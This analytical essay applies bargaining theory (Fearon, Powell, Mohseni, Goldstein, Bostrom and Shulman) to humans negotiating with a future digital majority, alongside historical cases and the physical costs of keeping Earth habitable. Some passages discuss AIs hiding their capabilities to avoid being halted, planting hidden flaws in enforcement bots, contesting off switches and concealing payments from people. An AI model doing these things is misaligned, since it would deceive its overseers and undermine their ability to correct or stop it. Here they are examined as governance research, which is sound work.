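A commitment problem arises when a party that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) showed how this can cause a war between two states that understand each other's strength and motives perfectly. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. The prospect of meeting again doesn't help, because the one who trusts the other may not live to retaliate.

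A change in relative strength creates a similar problem. Suppose two states divide 100 units a year. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of that and give the winner the rest. The stronger state has a 60 per cent chance of winning today, so fighting would bring it 48 units a year on average. By next year its chance will have fallen to 20 per cent. Its rival could then expect 64 units a year from a war and would refuse to settle for less, which leaves at most 36 for the declining state. Both states would prefer a permanent even split to fighting now, but the rival would have no reason to honour it next year. Even if the rival gave up all 100 units this year, that would make up for only about four years of receiving 36 units instead of 48. The declining state therefore attacks. Fearon stresses that it does so to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to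 be attacked.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) finds the same mechanism in several kinds of conflict. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting. In the example, the declining state fights if its chance of winning will drop by more than 25 percentage points in a year. If the same 40-point fall took ten years, the rival could compensate it for each small step, and they could avoid war. The declining state would still end up weak. People could likewise lose their bargaining power so slowly that they never had a good moment to resist, and end up just as badly off.

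### Halting growth that both sides want

People might be able to protect themselves by stopping AI development instead of starting a war. In a hypothetical case, people have 40 units and the digital side has 60. People can keep that division by halting growth. If they let growth continue, the total will reach 1,000, but the digital side will become strong enough to leave people only 20.

| | People | Digital side |
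|---|---|---|
| People halt growth | 40 | 60 |
| Growth continues without a binding promise | 20 | 980 |
| Growth continues with a binding promise | 50 | 950 |

Both sides prefer a split of 50 units for people and 950 for the digital side to a halt. The digital side could sincerely promise this split today. Once it was strong, though, it would gain another 30 units by breaking the promise, and by then a new generation of minds that had promised nothing might be in charge. People foresee this and halt, which loses them 10 units and the digital side 890. The digital side therefore has much more to gain from a way to make its promise binding.

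Mohseni proves a general version of this result. People halt whenever the later agreement would give them less than they would keep by halting. If they would halt at one level of AI independence and bargaining power, they would also halt at any higher level. If the AI could commit in advance to a later share, people would halt only when continuing could not make one side better off without hurting the other.

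Care for people could replace the promise, but moderate care can make matters worse. In a numerical example, Mohseni varies how independent and powerful the AI becomes. People halt wastefully in 65 per cent of cases if the AI doesn't care about them, and in 86 per cent if its care is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. An AI with that much care gives people all the resources in the first period, so they have more to lose by continuing. Wasteful halts disappear only when care exceeds about 0.995. The pattern makes sense, but the percentages depend on the values Mohseni chose.

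People also have to know when to halt an AI. Suppose they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such AIs are fairly rare, and continuing is worth 100 units to a highly capable AI. If the AI loses 10 units by hiding its ability, Mohseni's model implies that it will hide it unless tests catch more than 90 per cent of attempts to do so. An AI that cares about people would do the same if it valued continuing, so hidden ability would not be evidence of bad intentions. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

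The model assumes that a halt lasts. In reality, a halt would have to cover every country, as would a quota on digital minds. If one country didn't halt, people elsewhere would give up the benefits of growth and still face a stronger digital population. If the digital side expected the halt to collapse, it would have less reason to offer people 50.

### Why bargaining with AI may be especially fragile

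In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Simon Goldstein considers AIs with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. He argues that people and these AIs are unusually likely to miss deals that would benefit both.

One reason is that the two sides may disagree about who would win. Suppose two evenly matched sides are dividing 100 units, and a war would destroy a fifth of them. Each side can expect 40 from fighting, so both are better off with any split that gives each more than 40. But if each believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 56, and no split of 100 can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are likely because AI abilities are hard to measure, test scores don't translate into chances of victory, and there is no record of earlier wars between people and AIs. Some people may also refuse to believe that an AI could be a serious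 opponent.

Commitment is a second difficulty. AI abilities are growing, sometimes in sudden jumps, and AIs may speed up this growth by improving themselves. By Powell's reasoning, a sudden jump is more dangerous than the same gain made steadily.

A third difficulty is keeping a war limited. Human enemies often respect limits that both recognise without discussing them, such as a coastline or the rule against using nuclear weapons. Each side spares something of the other's because both have the same thing to lose. AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory for humans to spare in return.

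Goldstein would measure AI abilities more carefully, cap their growth, perhaps give AI systems some physical territory, and let them take part in democratic politics. The cap would be as hard to enforce as a halt. As in his work with Salib, Goldstein leaves out AIs vastly stronger than people, because he thinks models of war don't apply when the two sides are as unequal as a person and an anthill. A reader of the forum version of *Will AI and humanity go to war?* objected that negotiating with humans looks like a small part of the ants' survival problem. The period of rough equality therefore matters more, because it may be people's last chance to gain anything by bargaining.

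### Treaty bots

People could rely more on a promise if its enforcement didn't depend on the digital majority's continued goodwill. Treaty bots, the AI enforcers that Bostrom and Shulman propose, could apply terms too vague for an ordinary contract, such as a duty not to make human life much worse. For many agreements, a treaty bot would have to be at least as intelligent as a person.

The two sides could build the bot together, in a form that both understood, but this fails if one side can hide a flaw the other can't find. A digital engineer might, for instance, add a few lines to an enormous program that made the bot ignore violations after a certain date. Alternatively, people could design the bot themselves, and the digital side could inspect it before accepting it. People would then know that the digital side hadn't planted anything, but they might not be able to design a bot capable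 enough for the job.

Inspection is also dangerous because a more capable inspector might find a mistake that the human designers missed, accept the bot without mentioning it, and exploit the mistake years later. People could prevent this by keeping the design secret, but then the digital side would have no reason to trust the bot.

In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz described a simpler version of this idea, in which players commit themselves by showing each other the programs that will choose their moves. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that this approach has problems when players can't inspect the whole program, or when someone can change it after the inspection. Both are true of today's AI systems, since reading a trained network's weights doesn't reveal its goals and further training can alter the network.

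Writing the promise into an AI's instructions isn't enough either. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could convince weaker countries that it wouldn't use far superior AI to violate their sovereignty. One option is to include respect for that sovereignty in the principles its AI systems are trained to follow. But common training methods, including training on human feedback, sometimes fail to produce the intended behaviour.

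Hardware might enforce simpler terms. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices that users could lock into a set of rules for a fixed time. The users could not cancel the rules, and the devices could prove to others that the commitment was in place. If both sides agreed to renew the rules before they expired, one side's refusal to renew would warn the other while the old rules still applied. People could then halt growth, if they still had the power. They would also have to trust the devices, which would be difficult if digital minds had designed and manufactured them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) surveys many ways to check that countries are keeping such agreements, and concludes that these methods would probably not withstand superintelligent AI.

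A treaty bot would have to keep up with the minds it policed. Those minds might eventually outwit it if nobody upgraded it, but if it improved itself, its goals might change. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that earlier saved versions of a digital mind could review and veto later changes. That would help with small changes, but a saved copy of the original bot might understand a far more capable successor no better than people would.

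### Constitutions with copied guardians

A constitution could make a large body of digital officials responsible for protecting minority rights. Bostrom and Shulman think that exact copying could make these institutions extremely stable, because every new official would be as committed to minority rights as the first. Copying would also leave little room for selection among AI variants. They note that it could preserve a tyranny in the same way.

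Exact copies also share their weaknesses. An attacker who obtained one guardian could experiment until some argument or input corrupted it, then use the same method on the others. Suppose there are a million guardians and any given attack has a 1 per cent chance of corrupting one. The attack has almost no chance of corrupting a majority if the guardians' weaknesses are independent, but a 1 per cent chance of corrupting all of them if their weaknesses are identical. With identical weaknesses, an attacker who tries 100 independent methods has about a 63 per cent chance of success. Using several different designs would reduce this danger, but people would then have to check every design.

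People who couldn't follow the guardians' reasoning would also struggle to recognise a bad ruling. For example, the guardians might rule that people's guaranteed share of wealth doesn't include a new kind of asset that no human understands. If that asset later made up most of the economy, people could lose nearly everything without being able to show that anyone had broken the constitution.

### Assets and powers handed over in advance

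The digital side could instead pay people before it became strong, but this helps only if people can use up the payment in time or if it makes them harder to rob later. In the example with a total of 1,000, people expect to keep only 20 if growth continues, because that is all they could hold on to against a stronger digital side. An extra 25 now would make growth better for them than a halt if they could keep it, but the digital side could later take it back.

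People might therefore ask for a source of power, such as control of chip factories or an off switch. Powell discusses a model by Fearon in which two states bargain over land that also makes its owner stronger. They can avoid war through a series of concessions if each one changes the balance of power only slightly. Bargaining can break down over a mountain pass if losing it would suddenly make one side much weaker.

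An off switch resembles such a pass, because an AI that accepts one is at the mercy of whoever holds it. Goldstein expects compromise to be unusually difficult over off switches and over whether AIs may improve themselves, since even a limited right to self-improvement shifts power. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes a related danger for states, whose commitments about their AI could help adversaries coerce them. People with an off switch could use it to demand ever more, so the digital side would want it to work only after a serious breach. Someone would then have to decide whether a breach had occurred, which might require a treaty bot.

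If people didn't understand digital technology, they might not know what they had received. The switch could shut down every data centre on their list while copies kept running elsewhere. The factories could soon be worthless because digital engineers had already invented a better kind of chip. People could test the switch and appoint human managers to the factories without discovering either problem.

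### Reputation

Digital minds might keep a promise to people because other digital minds or foreign governments might stop trusting them if they broke it. *Conditional Recall* notes that reputation works only when monitoring is accurate and players are patient. Outsiders might not hear of a breach if people couldn't prove it. For example, a digital fund could pay people half of what it owed and hide the rest in accounts that no human could follow.

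Reputation would also matter less to digital minds that had better evidence about one another. Companies look at a partner's record because they can't check its intentions directly. If digital minds could reliably inspect each other's programs, they might confirm that a partner would cheat people but never another digital mind. Robbing people would then do little harm to that partner's dealings with other digital minds. Even human governments, which can't inspect one another this way, have broken treaties with groups too weak to punish them.

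People could at least build a record of keeping their promises to digital minds. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that early AIs may deserve compensation for restrictions imposed on them for public safety. Their makers could store copies of them and compensate them once it was safe. Keeping such promises might show digital minds that people are worth dealing with, but it couldn't bind a majority that no longer wanted anything from people.

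### How reliable the protection would have to be

Bostrom and Shulman are concerned that upheavals might speed up in a digital society, in which case any of these devices would have to be much more reliable. Suppose people are to have a 95 per cent chance of getting through an 80-year lifetime without expropriation. If upheavals follow the calendar, the risk can be about 6 in 10,000 per year. But if digital minds think 1,000 times as fast as people, they do 80,000 years of thinking in that lifetime. If upheavals keep pace with that thinking, the risk can be no more than about 6 in 10 million per year of digital thinking.

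Political risk probably doesn't rise in proportion to thinking speed. Digital minds could plot, negotiate and change their ideology faster than people, but they would still have to wait for mines, power stations and weapons. The telegraph carried messages thousands of times faster than horses, but revolutions did not become thousands of times more common. A faster society could also use its extra thinking time to uncover plots and settle disputes.

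Even so, if a small part of the risk did speed up, it could matter a great deal. Suppose the risk of expropriation is 1 per cent a year, which gives a person about a 45 per cent chance of avoiding it for 80 years. If a tenth of that risk came from causes that sped up 1,000 times, people would face about one expropriation a year. If only a thousandth of the risk sped up that much, the yearly risk would double to 2 per cent, and the chance of avoiding expropriation for 80 years would fall to about 20 per cent.

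These calculations assume that each year carries a new, independent risk of failure. But a well-designed institution might be safe for all 80,000 digital years, while a badly designed one might fail in its first week. If so, a person's safety would depend less on how fast digital minds think than on whether the original design was sound. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that people would need peace and economic protections far more stable than any in history.

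### Terms that could last for millions of years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence would make it feasible to preserve detailed values perfectly. They say institutions built on it could then pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

Earlier institutions could leave written rules, but their founders died and later generations interpreted the rules differently. *AGI and lock-in* points out that advanced AI would allow an institution to preserve entire minds, so later officials could ask a stored mind what a rule was meant to do. The institution could keep copies in many places and repair damage with error-correcting codes. Finnveden and colleagues also discuss other causes of past institutional change, including foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, and new technologies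 that favoured different values. Digital officials need not age, and an institution that governed the whole world would have no foreign enemies. The paper treats whether anyone will build such institutions, and whether they would be good, as separate questions.

The same methods could preserve almost any set of values, so they would maintain a division of 20 and 980 as reliably as one of 50 and 950. They could also make a drafting mistake permanent, such as a payment that ignored rising prices or a definition of "person" that left out people who later chose emulation. Voters can amend an ordinary constitution, but guardians built to resist every change would resist corrections too. Because people would write the terms while they were strong, a permanent injustice could also harm digital minds.

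Bostrom and Shulman warn against making too many specific, permanent choices early, especially any that could remove the will to reverse them. Mohseni recommends building commitment devices while people can still halt the transition, because a later deal would reflect the digital side's greater power. Both recommendations are sensible, but they conflict. An expiry date would limit the damage from a bad agreement, but it would reopen negotiations when people were weaker.

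A possible compromise is to make only a few minimum protections very hard to change and let the two sides revise everything else by agreement. People would still need a way to correct those protections, perhaps through several votes spread over many years. But very persuasive digital minds might use the same procedure to talk people into giving them up. Making the protections harder to change would reduce that risk, but any mistakes in them would also take longer to fix.

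## What happened to outnumbered or weakening groups in history

Native American nations, white South Africans and Lebanese Christians all negotiated with populations that outnumbered them or soon would, and all wanted terms that would last after their own power declined. Some of those terms held up much better than others.

### Native American nations and the United States

The early United States had good reasons to buy Native land instead of seizing it. The federal government had little money and no large standing army, and it feared that Native nations might side with a European power. In 1790 Congress banned purchases of Native land except by public treaty under federal authority. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1792 that he would rather send troops against white intruders than fight a war costing taxpayers a thousand times what the intruders' settlements were worth. The Hoover Institution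 counts some 375 treaties since 1778 and says none ended well for the tribes.

*Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) uses economics to explain why settlers stopped buying land and began taking it. Fighting is wasteful, so both sides normally do better by bargaining. The price of land depends on what each side expects to get from a fight (its disagreement point). If fighting becomes cheaper for settlers, they will pay less for land, and once it is cheaper than bargaining, they will stop buying.

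Suppose, with invented numbers, that some land is worth 100 to settlers, and that negotiating and surveying a purchase costs them 20.

| Who fights | Settlers' chance of winning | War costs that settlers bear | Settlers' expected gain from war | Most they would pay for the land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers' own militia | 60% | 50 | 10 | 70 |
| Army that taxpayers fund | 60% | 5 | 55 | 25 |
| Stronger army that taxpayers fund | 90% | 5 | 85 | They prefer war |

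If the land is worth 80 to the tribe and a war would cost it 20, the tribe will accept any price above 12 in the first two rows. A sale is still possible after taxpayers start to fund the army, but at a much lower price. In the last row, settlers would rather fight than take the land as a gift, because negotiating and surveying would still cost them 20.

Anderson and McChesney attribute much of the change to the standing army, which grew during the Mexican War of the 1840s and again in the Civil War. It let settlers pass the cost of fighting to taxpayers, and it gave officers careers that depended on war. Clear land rights also mattered, according to The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, a sympathetic summary of the theory. Farming nations in the east had recognised boundaries, while many Plains peoples followed bison herds and had more trouble enforcing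 claims to particular places.

The record of treaties and battles with Native American tribes fits this account. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. Congress ended treaty-making in 1871. But immigration, railways and the demand for land all grew over the same period, so the timing doesn't show that the army was the main cause of the shift. The count of battles is also rough, since Friedman (2014) finds that there are no reliable estimates of how much fighting took place.

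*The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, a polemical essay from the Independent Institute that accepts much of the theory, objects that Anderson and McChesney don't explain why the army replaced militias. It attributes the change to railway companies and their political allies, who wanted the land cleared. If that is even partly right, the stronger side spent money to make land easier to take, rather than simply finding that it had become easier.

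Many treaties also resembled ordinary trade less than the count suggests. In *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, the legal scholar Kades accepts that the United States took little land by direct force, but argues that its methods ranged from free purchase to conquest, and that it combined them to get land at the lowest cost. Disease and the destruction of game weakened Native nations at far less expense to the United States than war could. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court confirmed that only the federal government could acquire Native land, so settlers could not bid up its price. In Mohseni's model, people who faced a single AI buyer would be in a similar position.

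Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, model this kind of pressure as a formal game. Settlers first choose how much violence to use, and the Native people choose how strongly to resist. The settlers then offer a payment, and a refusal means war. In the model, settlers use violence early to pay less later. In an invented example, settlers first drive away the animals a tribe hunts, so that the land is worth only 50 to the tribe, and the lowest price the tribe will accept falls from 12 to zero. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, tested the effect of force on actual treaties and concluded that the government used its military strength to reduce what it paid.

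Signed agreements often failed too. The Cherokee had farms, recognised borders and, from 1832, a Supreme Court ruling that Georgia's laws had no force on their territory. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed the territory away against the wishes of the nation's government, and the army later marched the inhabitants west. In California, more than 100 nations signed 18 treaties in 1851, giving up about 66.5 million acres and keeping about 8.5 million. The Senate refused to ratify them, and the nations lost their land without compensation. Jefferson's government had kept its word partly because war was expensive. Later governments had less to fear from breaking their word, an example of the commitment problem.

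Some promises regained force much later. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed the Sioux compensation for the Black Hills, which Congress had taken in 1877. The Sioux have refused the money and still want the land.

American courts protected settlers' property from other settlers while Native land was being seized. Hanson argues that robbing one group makes everyone else's property less safe, but this concern did not stop the seizures, probably because few settlers thought they could be next. Native nations, however, had a separate legal status, and most of their members were not US citizens until 1924. The case is therefore stronger evidence against relying on law in general than against Hanson's proposal for a single shared law.

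### White South Africans after apartheid

White South Africans negotiated while they still controlled the state. They made up about 11 per cent of the population in the 1996 census, but in the early 1990s they ran the army, the police and the senior civil service, and owned most of the farmland and large companies. The governing National Party wanted permanent power-sharing. In 1992 Joe Slovo, a leader of the South African Communist Party and an ally of Nelson Mandela, suggested that the African National Congress (ANC) offer to share power for a limited time instead.

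Under South Africa's interim constitution of 1993, for up to five years, any party with 5 per cent of the seats in the National Assembly could claim places in the cabinet, and any party with 20 per cent could name a deputy president. The constitution also protected the jobs and pensions of existing officials. The National Party won just over 20 per cent in 1994, and its leader, F. W. de Klerk, became a deputy president. The party left the government in 1996, and the final constitution has no such rule. Many white officials later took severance payments, and a 1998 law required larger employers to take steps to employ more of the people whom apartheid had excluded.

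The property clause, Section 25 of South Africa's final constitution, was meant to last. The clause, which the *Expropriation Act, 2024* (2024) quotes, forbids arbitrary deprivation of property. The state may expropriate for a public purpose or in the public interest, but compensation must be "just and equitable". The clause also commits the state to land reform. It therefore gives owners a right to fair treatment but does not guarantee that they will keep their property or receive its full market price.

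Land has changed hands slowly. The first ANC government hoped to transfer 30 per cent of white-owned farmland within five years and fell far short. In 2017 a government audit found that white people still held 72 per cent of the farmland owned by individuals, though they made up only about 7 per cent of the population in the 2022 census.

In December 2021, South Africa's parliament tried to amend the constitution's property clause to state explicitly that compensation for expropriated land could be zero. The amendment needed 267 of the 400 votes in the National Assembly and got 204. The ANC and the Economic Freedom Fighters had 274 seats between them, enough to pass an amendment together, but the Economic Freedom Fighters voted against this one because they wanted far more radical land reform. White landowners kept the existing wording partly because the parties that wanted to change it could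 not agree on how.

The government then turned to ordinary legislation. In January 2025, President Cyril Ramaphosa signed a new Expropriation Act, which allows the state to take land without paying for it in some cases, such as when the land is abandoned, if that is just and equitable. The proclamation needed to bring the Act into force had not appeared by June 2026, according to Moonstone's *SCA’s property rights ruling has lessons for new expropriation law*.

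The ANC lost its majority in 2024 and formed a coalition that includes the Democratic Alliance, the party most white voters support. Even though it is in government, the Democratic Alliance has joined two campaigning organisations in challenging the Act (Hawker, 2026, *Unpacked*). The Western Cape High Court heard the case in August 2026 and will give its judgment later.

The two sides in court disagree less about the constitution than the public argument suggests. A lawyer challenging the Expropriation Act argued that its new provisions are unnecessary because section 25 of the constitution already allows compensation below market value, according to the Sunday Times' *Expropriation Act's no-compensation provisions undermine constitution* (2026). The president's lawyer argued that section 25 already allows zero compensation in some circumstances, as Briefly News' *Expropriation Act is constitutionally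 sound* reports. A land-rights group defending the Act says inflated costs have slowed land reform, according to the Legal Resources Centre's *AFRA Defends the Constitutionality of the Expropriation Act in Landmark Court Challenge*.

South African courts still rule against the state. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Appeal struck down the city of Tshwane's attempt to expropriate private land whose occupants the city had been ordered to rehouse, according to Bizcommunity's *SCA denies Tshwane's land expropriation bid, enforces eviction order* (2026).

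More than thirty years after giving up control, white South Africans have lost their special political privileges but kept most of their property. Their economic importance is one likely reason they kept it. Owners and skilled workers could emigrate, and a government that frightened them away would have lost taxes and investment. But bargaining power may explain only part of the result, because the ANC had committed itself, decades before it took power, to a country that belonged to all its people.

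### Lebanon's fixed quotas

Lebanon's leaders fixed shares of power by religion. According to Country Studies, the French administration's 1932 census counted 861,399 Lebanese, including people living abroad, and identified most of them as Christians. The majority was slight, and the count may have exaggerated it. The Nation's *In Lebanon, a Census Is Too Dangerous to Implement* reports that some academics suspect officials deliberately overcounted emigrants, many of whom were Maronites, the largest Christian community.

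The National Pact, an unwritten agreement of 1943, relied on that census. It gave Christians six seats in parliament for every five held by Muslims and Druze. It also reserved the post of president for a Maronite, prime minister for a Sunni Muslim and speaker for a Shia Muslim. When the civil war began, parliament therefore had 54 seats for Christians and 45 for Muslims and Druze.

By then Muslims were probably a majority, but nobody could prove it, because governments avoided holding another census. Christian leaders feared that they would lose their privileges if new figures came out. Because there was no agreed way to update the ratio, anyone who challenged it was also challenging the whole settlement.

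Lebanon's civil war lasted from 1975 to 1990 and killed more than 150,000 people, most of them civilians, according to Jadaliyya's *The Magic of Mutual Coexistence in Lebanon* (2019). In October 1989, members of the Lebanese parliament met in Taif, Saudi Arabia, and agreed to divide seats equally between Christians and Muslims and to move many of the president's powers to the cabinet. The Taif Agreement also called for an eventual end to sectarian politics, which has not happened. A CIA estimate from around 2020 put Christians at about a third of the population, so each Christian still has about twice the parliamentary representation of a Muslim or Druze citizen.

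Few scholars blame the war on the quotas alone. Bahout (Carnegie Endowment, 2016) says the flaws of the sectarian system "in part" led Lebanon into it. MERIP's *Lebanon's 15-Year War, 1975-1990* (1990) lists unequal power alongside the gap between rich and poor. Christians were overrepresented among the rich and Shia among the poor, although every sect had extremes of both. Donohue, in *Changing the Lebanese Constitution*, thinks much more than the constitution lay behind the fighting. Armed Palestinian groups had made Lebanon a base for their conflict with Israel, and both Syria and Israel sent in troops.

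The peace that followed the Taif Agreement is also evidence that quotas alone did not cause the war, since the agreement kept them and changed only the proportions. But Syrian soldiers backed the new arrangement, and Syria oversaw it until 2005. In Bahout's view, Syria both managed and worsened the rivalry between Sunni and Shia. Since 2005, Lebanon has gone without a president for long periods, most recently from October 2022 to January 2025. The quotas have protected Christian offices much better than Christians' ability to govern, and many Christians have left. About 30 per cent of the pre-war population emigrated, according to figures in Jadaliyya.

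### The cases side by side

| | Native American nations | White South Africans | Lebanese Christians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the majority need their skills or capital? | At first, for trade and as allies; much less later | Yes, for taxes, investment and skilled work | Partly, since many were prosperous |
| Did outsiders enforce the terms? | No | No, although some foreign governments applied pressure | Syria did after 1989, for its own purposes |
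| Was the majority divided? | Yes, but Native people could not vote in its elections | Yes, and white voters could support allies | Yes, mainly between Sunni and Shia |
| Could the terms adjust? | Yes, usually in the stronger side's favour | Yes, through expiry dates, courts and elections | Not by any agreed procedure before the war |

Being needed seems to have helped outnumbered or weakening groups. Native nations got their best terms while they could supply furs or join an enemy, but settlers mostly wanted land, which they could use without Native people. White South Africans owned businesses that others could not easily have run at short notice. Both cases are consistent with Mohseni's view that trade protects a group only while others need it. South Africa has since trained many more Black professionals and managers, and the property clause has survived. But the country still needs its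 white citizens' capital and skills, so this is a weak test of whether protection outlasts usefulness.

Enforcement by outside powers was unreliable or had harmful side effects. After defeating France in 1763, Britain barred colonists from settling west of the Appalachians, but it lost control of that land twenty years later. Syria kept Lebanon's political settlement in place but gained much power over the country. South Africa's Expropriation Act helped prompt President Trump to end US aid, according to Engineering News' *AfriForum challenges constitutionality of Expropriation Act in court*, but the cut hurt many people who had nothing to do with the law. People facing a worldwide digital majority would have no foreign power to call on, unless rival digital blocs filled that role.

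A divided majority protects a minority only if the minority can take advantage of the division. The House of Representatives passed the Indian Removal Act of 1830 by a handful of votes out of nearly 200. Native nations had many sympathisers there but no votes of their own, which might have tipped the balance. By contrast, white South Africans can vote, and Lebanese Christians have reserved seats in parliament. In the years after Syria's withdrawal from Lebanon, one large Christian party sided with the Shia movement Hezbollah while others joined its Sunni rivals. Both alliances needed Christian partners, so Christians had influence even though they were divided.

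Flexible terms were not always better. The United States renegotiated treaties repeatedly, and Native nations generally lost land each time. But Lebanon's ratio could not change with the population, which made a peaceful correction harder. South Africa's negotiators let the most visible privileges lapse on an agreed timetable and protected property with a rule that covers everyone. Changing that rule requires two-thirds of the National Assembly and the support of six of the nine provinces. This is close to the compromise of making a few minimum protections hard to change and leaving the rest open. It worked for a minority that had kept its votes and most of its wealth.

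### How far the analogy reaches

All these groups were human and had similar abilities. An ANC government could train engineers to replace those who left, and Native armies could learn to use the same rifles as settlers. South Africa's black majority never stopped needing white South Africans altogether. But humans might never be able to catch up with digital minds, so a digital majority could stop needing them, as farmers stopped needing horses.

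Members of outnumbered human groups could also join the other group or leave. John Ross, the Cherokee chief who led the fight against removal, had mostly Scottish ancestors. Such family ties did not save the Cherokee, but over generations they can blur the line between two populations. Emulation might blur the line between people and digital minds, though only for people willing to give up their bodies. Emigration gave white South Africans and Lebanese Christians a way out, and made governments wary of driving away skilled workers, but biological humans would have nowhere to go if digital minds ran the whole planet's economy.

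These changes took decades. South Africans have had about thirty years to test their property clause, but a fast-moving digital society could put such a clause under the same strain much sooner.

Some differences could make people's prospects better. Settlers wanted the land that Native nations lived on, whereas digital minds might get most of what they want elsewhere. Engineers might also be able to design digital minds' values in advance, which nobody could do with settlers or South African voters.

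Historical cases can still disprove sweeping claims. They show that a minority can lose control of the state and keep most of its property for a generation, and that a country that takes pride in property rights can strip a whole class of owners of their land. But we can't estimate how likely either outcome is for biological humans from three cases chosen because they illustrate the problem.

The neighbouring case of Zimbabwe gives a very different impression. The agreement that led to its independence in 1980 reserved 20 of the 100 seats in the lower house for white voters for at least seven years, and barred the government for ten years from forcing most farmers to sell. Those terms also expired, and from 2000 the government seized most white-owned commercial farms, although the country depended heavily on their exports. Before the hearing on South Africa's Expropriation Act, the head of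 AfriForum, one of the groups challenging it, cited Zimbabwe as a warning, according to The Citizen's *High Court showdown* (2026).

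## What it would cost to keep the Earth fit for people

A farmer who lost his land in Zimbabwe could move to a city or abroad and still find air, water and a climate fit for people. A digital population could take those away without seizing anyone's property, for instance by running so many machines that the planet overheated.

### What people need and digital minds do not

People can live only within a narrow range of conditions. In very hot and humid air, sweat stops cooling the body, and even a healthy person resting in the shade eventually dies. The highest permanent town is about 5,100 metres up, where each breath contains about half as much oxygen as at sea level. Growing food uses about 70 per cent of the fresh water that people withdraw from rivers, lakes and wells. Farmland and pasture cover about 48 million square kilometres, nearly a third of all land, and they depend on living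 soil, pollinating insects and a fairly steady climate.

Digital minds need electricity, materials and a way to get rid of heat. They can work in the dark or in a vacuum, and oxygen and moisture corrode their hardware. A hotter Earth would make cooling more expensive, but chips can run at temperatures that would kill every person and crop.

Keeping people alive could take far fewer resources than keeping the Earth as it is. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts. Farmland and pasture receive more than 10,000 times that much power in sunlight. An AI that wanted only to keep people alive could make their food in factories and house them in sealed shelters.

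### The Earth's share of the sunlight

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts and the Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ of them, or 4.5 parts in 10 billion. Yudkowsky gets the same fraction from the Earth's size and its distance from the Sun. A civilisation could in theory surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson swarm) and leave a gap for the Earth's light. The sunlight it gave up would be less than a 200,000th of the 0.01 per cent share that Shulman and Bostrom suggest for people.

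That figure is a minimum, because it assumes that each collector turns aside whenever it would block the Earth's light. If the collectors couldn't do this, the swarm would have to leave a band open all the way round the Sun, following the Earth's orbit, and the share of the Sun's light it missed would rise to about 4 parts in 100,000.

The swarm would also have to keep its waste heat away from the Earth. Nearly all the energy that collectors absorb eventually leaves them as infrared radiation. If collectors inside the Earth's orbit radiated evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive about as much energy from them as it now gets from the Sun, on top of the sunlight through the gap. The combined heat would make the planet uninhabitable. Designers could point the radiators elsewhere, but an agreement that mentioned only sunlight would not protect people from this heat.

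The Earth's material is worth more than the sunlight that falls on it. The planet has about half the combined mass of the four rocky planets, and pulling it apart would take only about a week of the Sun's energy output. A civilisation confined to the inner solar system would give up a great deal of rock and metal by sparing it. The loss would be tiny only for a civilisation that could reach many other stars.

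### Heat and land while industry is on the Earth

People now use about 20 terawatts of power, nearly all of which ends up as heat. Spread over the Earth's surface, that heat is about 0.04 watts per square metre. Using a hundred times as much power would release about 4 watts per square metre. That is close to the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2021 at about 3.9 watts per square metre. The panel estimated that such a doubling would eventually warm the Earth by about 3°C.

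| Energy use, compared with today | Years to reach it at 30% annual growth | Heat released per square metre | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9 | 0.4 watts | A tenth of the effect of doubled carbon dioxide |
| 100 times | 18 | 4 watts | About the same as doubled carbon dioxide |
| 1,000 times | 26 | 39 watts | About a sixth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs |

This heat would add to the warming from greenhouse gases. It would stop when the machines stopped, whereas carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries.

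The table applies to nuclear power, fossil fuels and power beamed down from space. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because the Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but they take up land. If each square metre gets 200 watts of sunlight on average, and panels turn a fifth of that into electricity, supplying 100 times the energy used today would take about 50 million square kilometres, slightly more than all the world's farmland and pasture.

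The cost of protecting the Earth therefore depends on what one compares it with. In a hypothetical case, digital firms agree to stop at 50 times today's energy use. They reach that limit after 15 years, and growth can resume in space only five years later. Without the limit, 30 per cent annual growth would have made the economy 3.7 times as large over those five years, so by the end the firms are producing nearly three-quarters less than they could have.

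Over the very long run, the same delay loses almost nothing. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that the expansion of the universe puts about one part in five billion of the reachable universe out of reach each year, so waiting five years loses about a billionth of it.

### Why a small cost might go unpaid

Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development say that superintelligent AIs will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky replies that Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods magnate, won't send a stranger $77, though he could easily afford to. The Earth receives about the same fraction of the Sun's light as $77 was of Arnault's fortune of about $170 billion.

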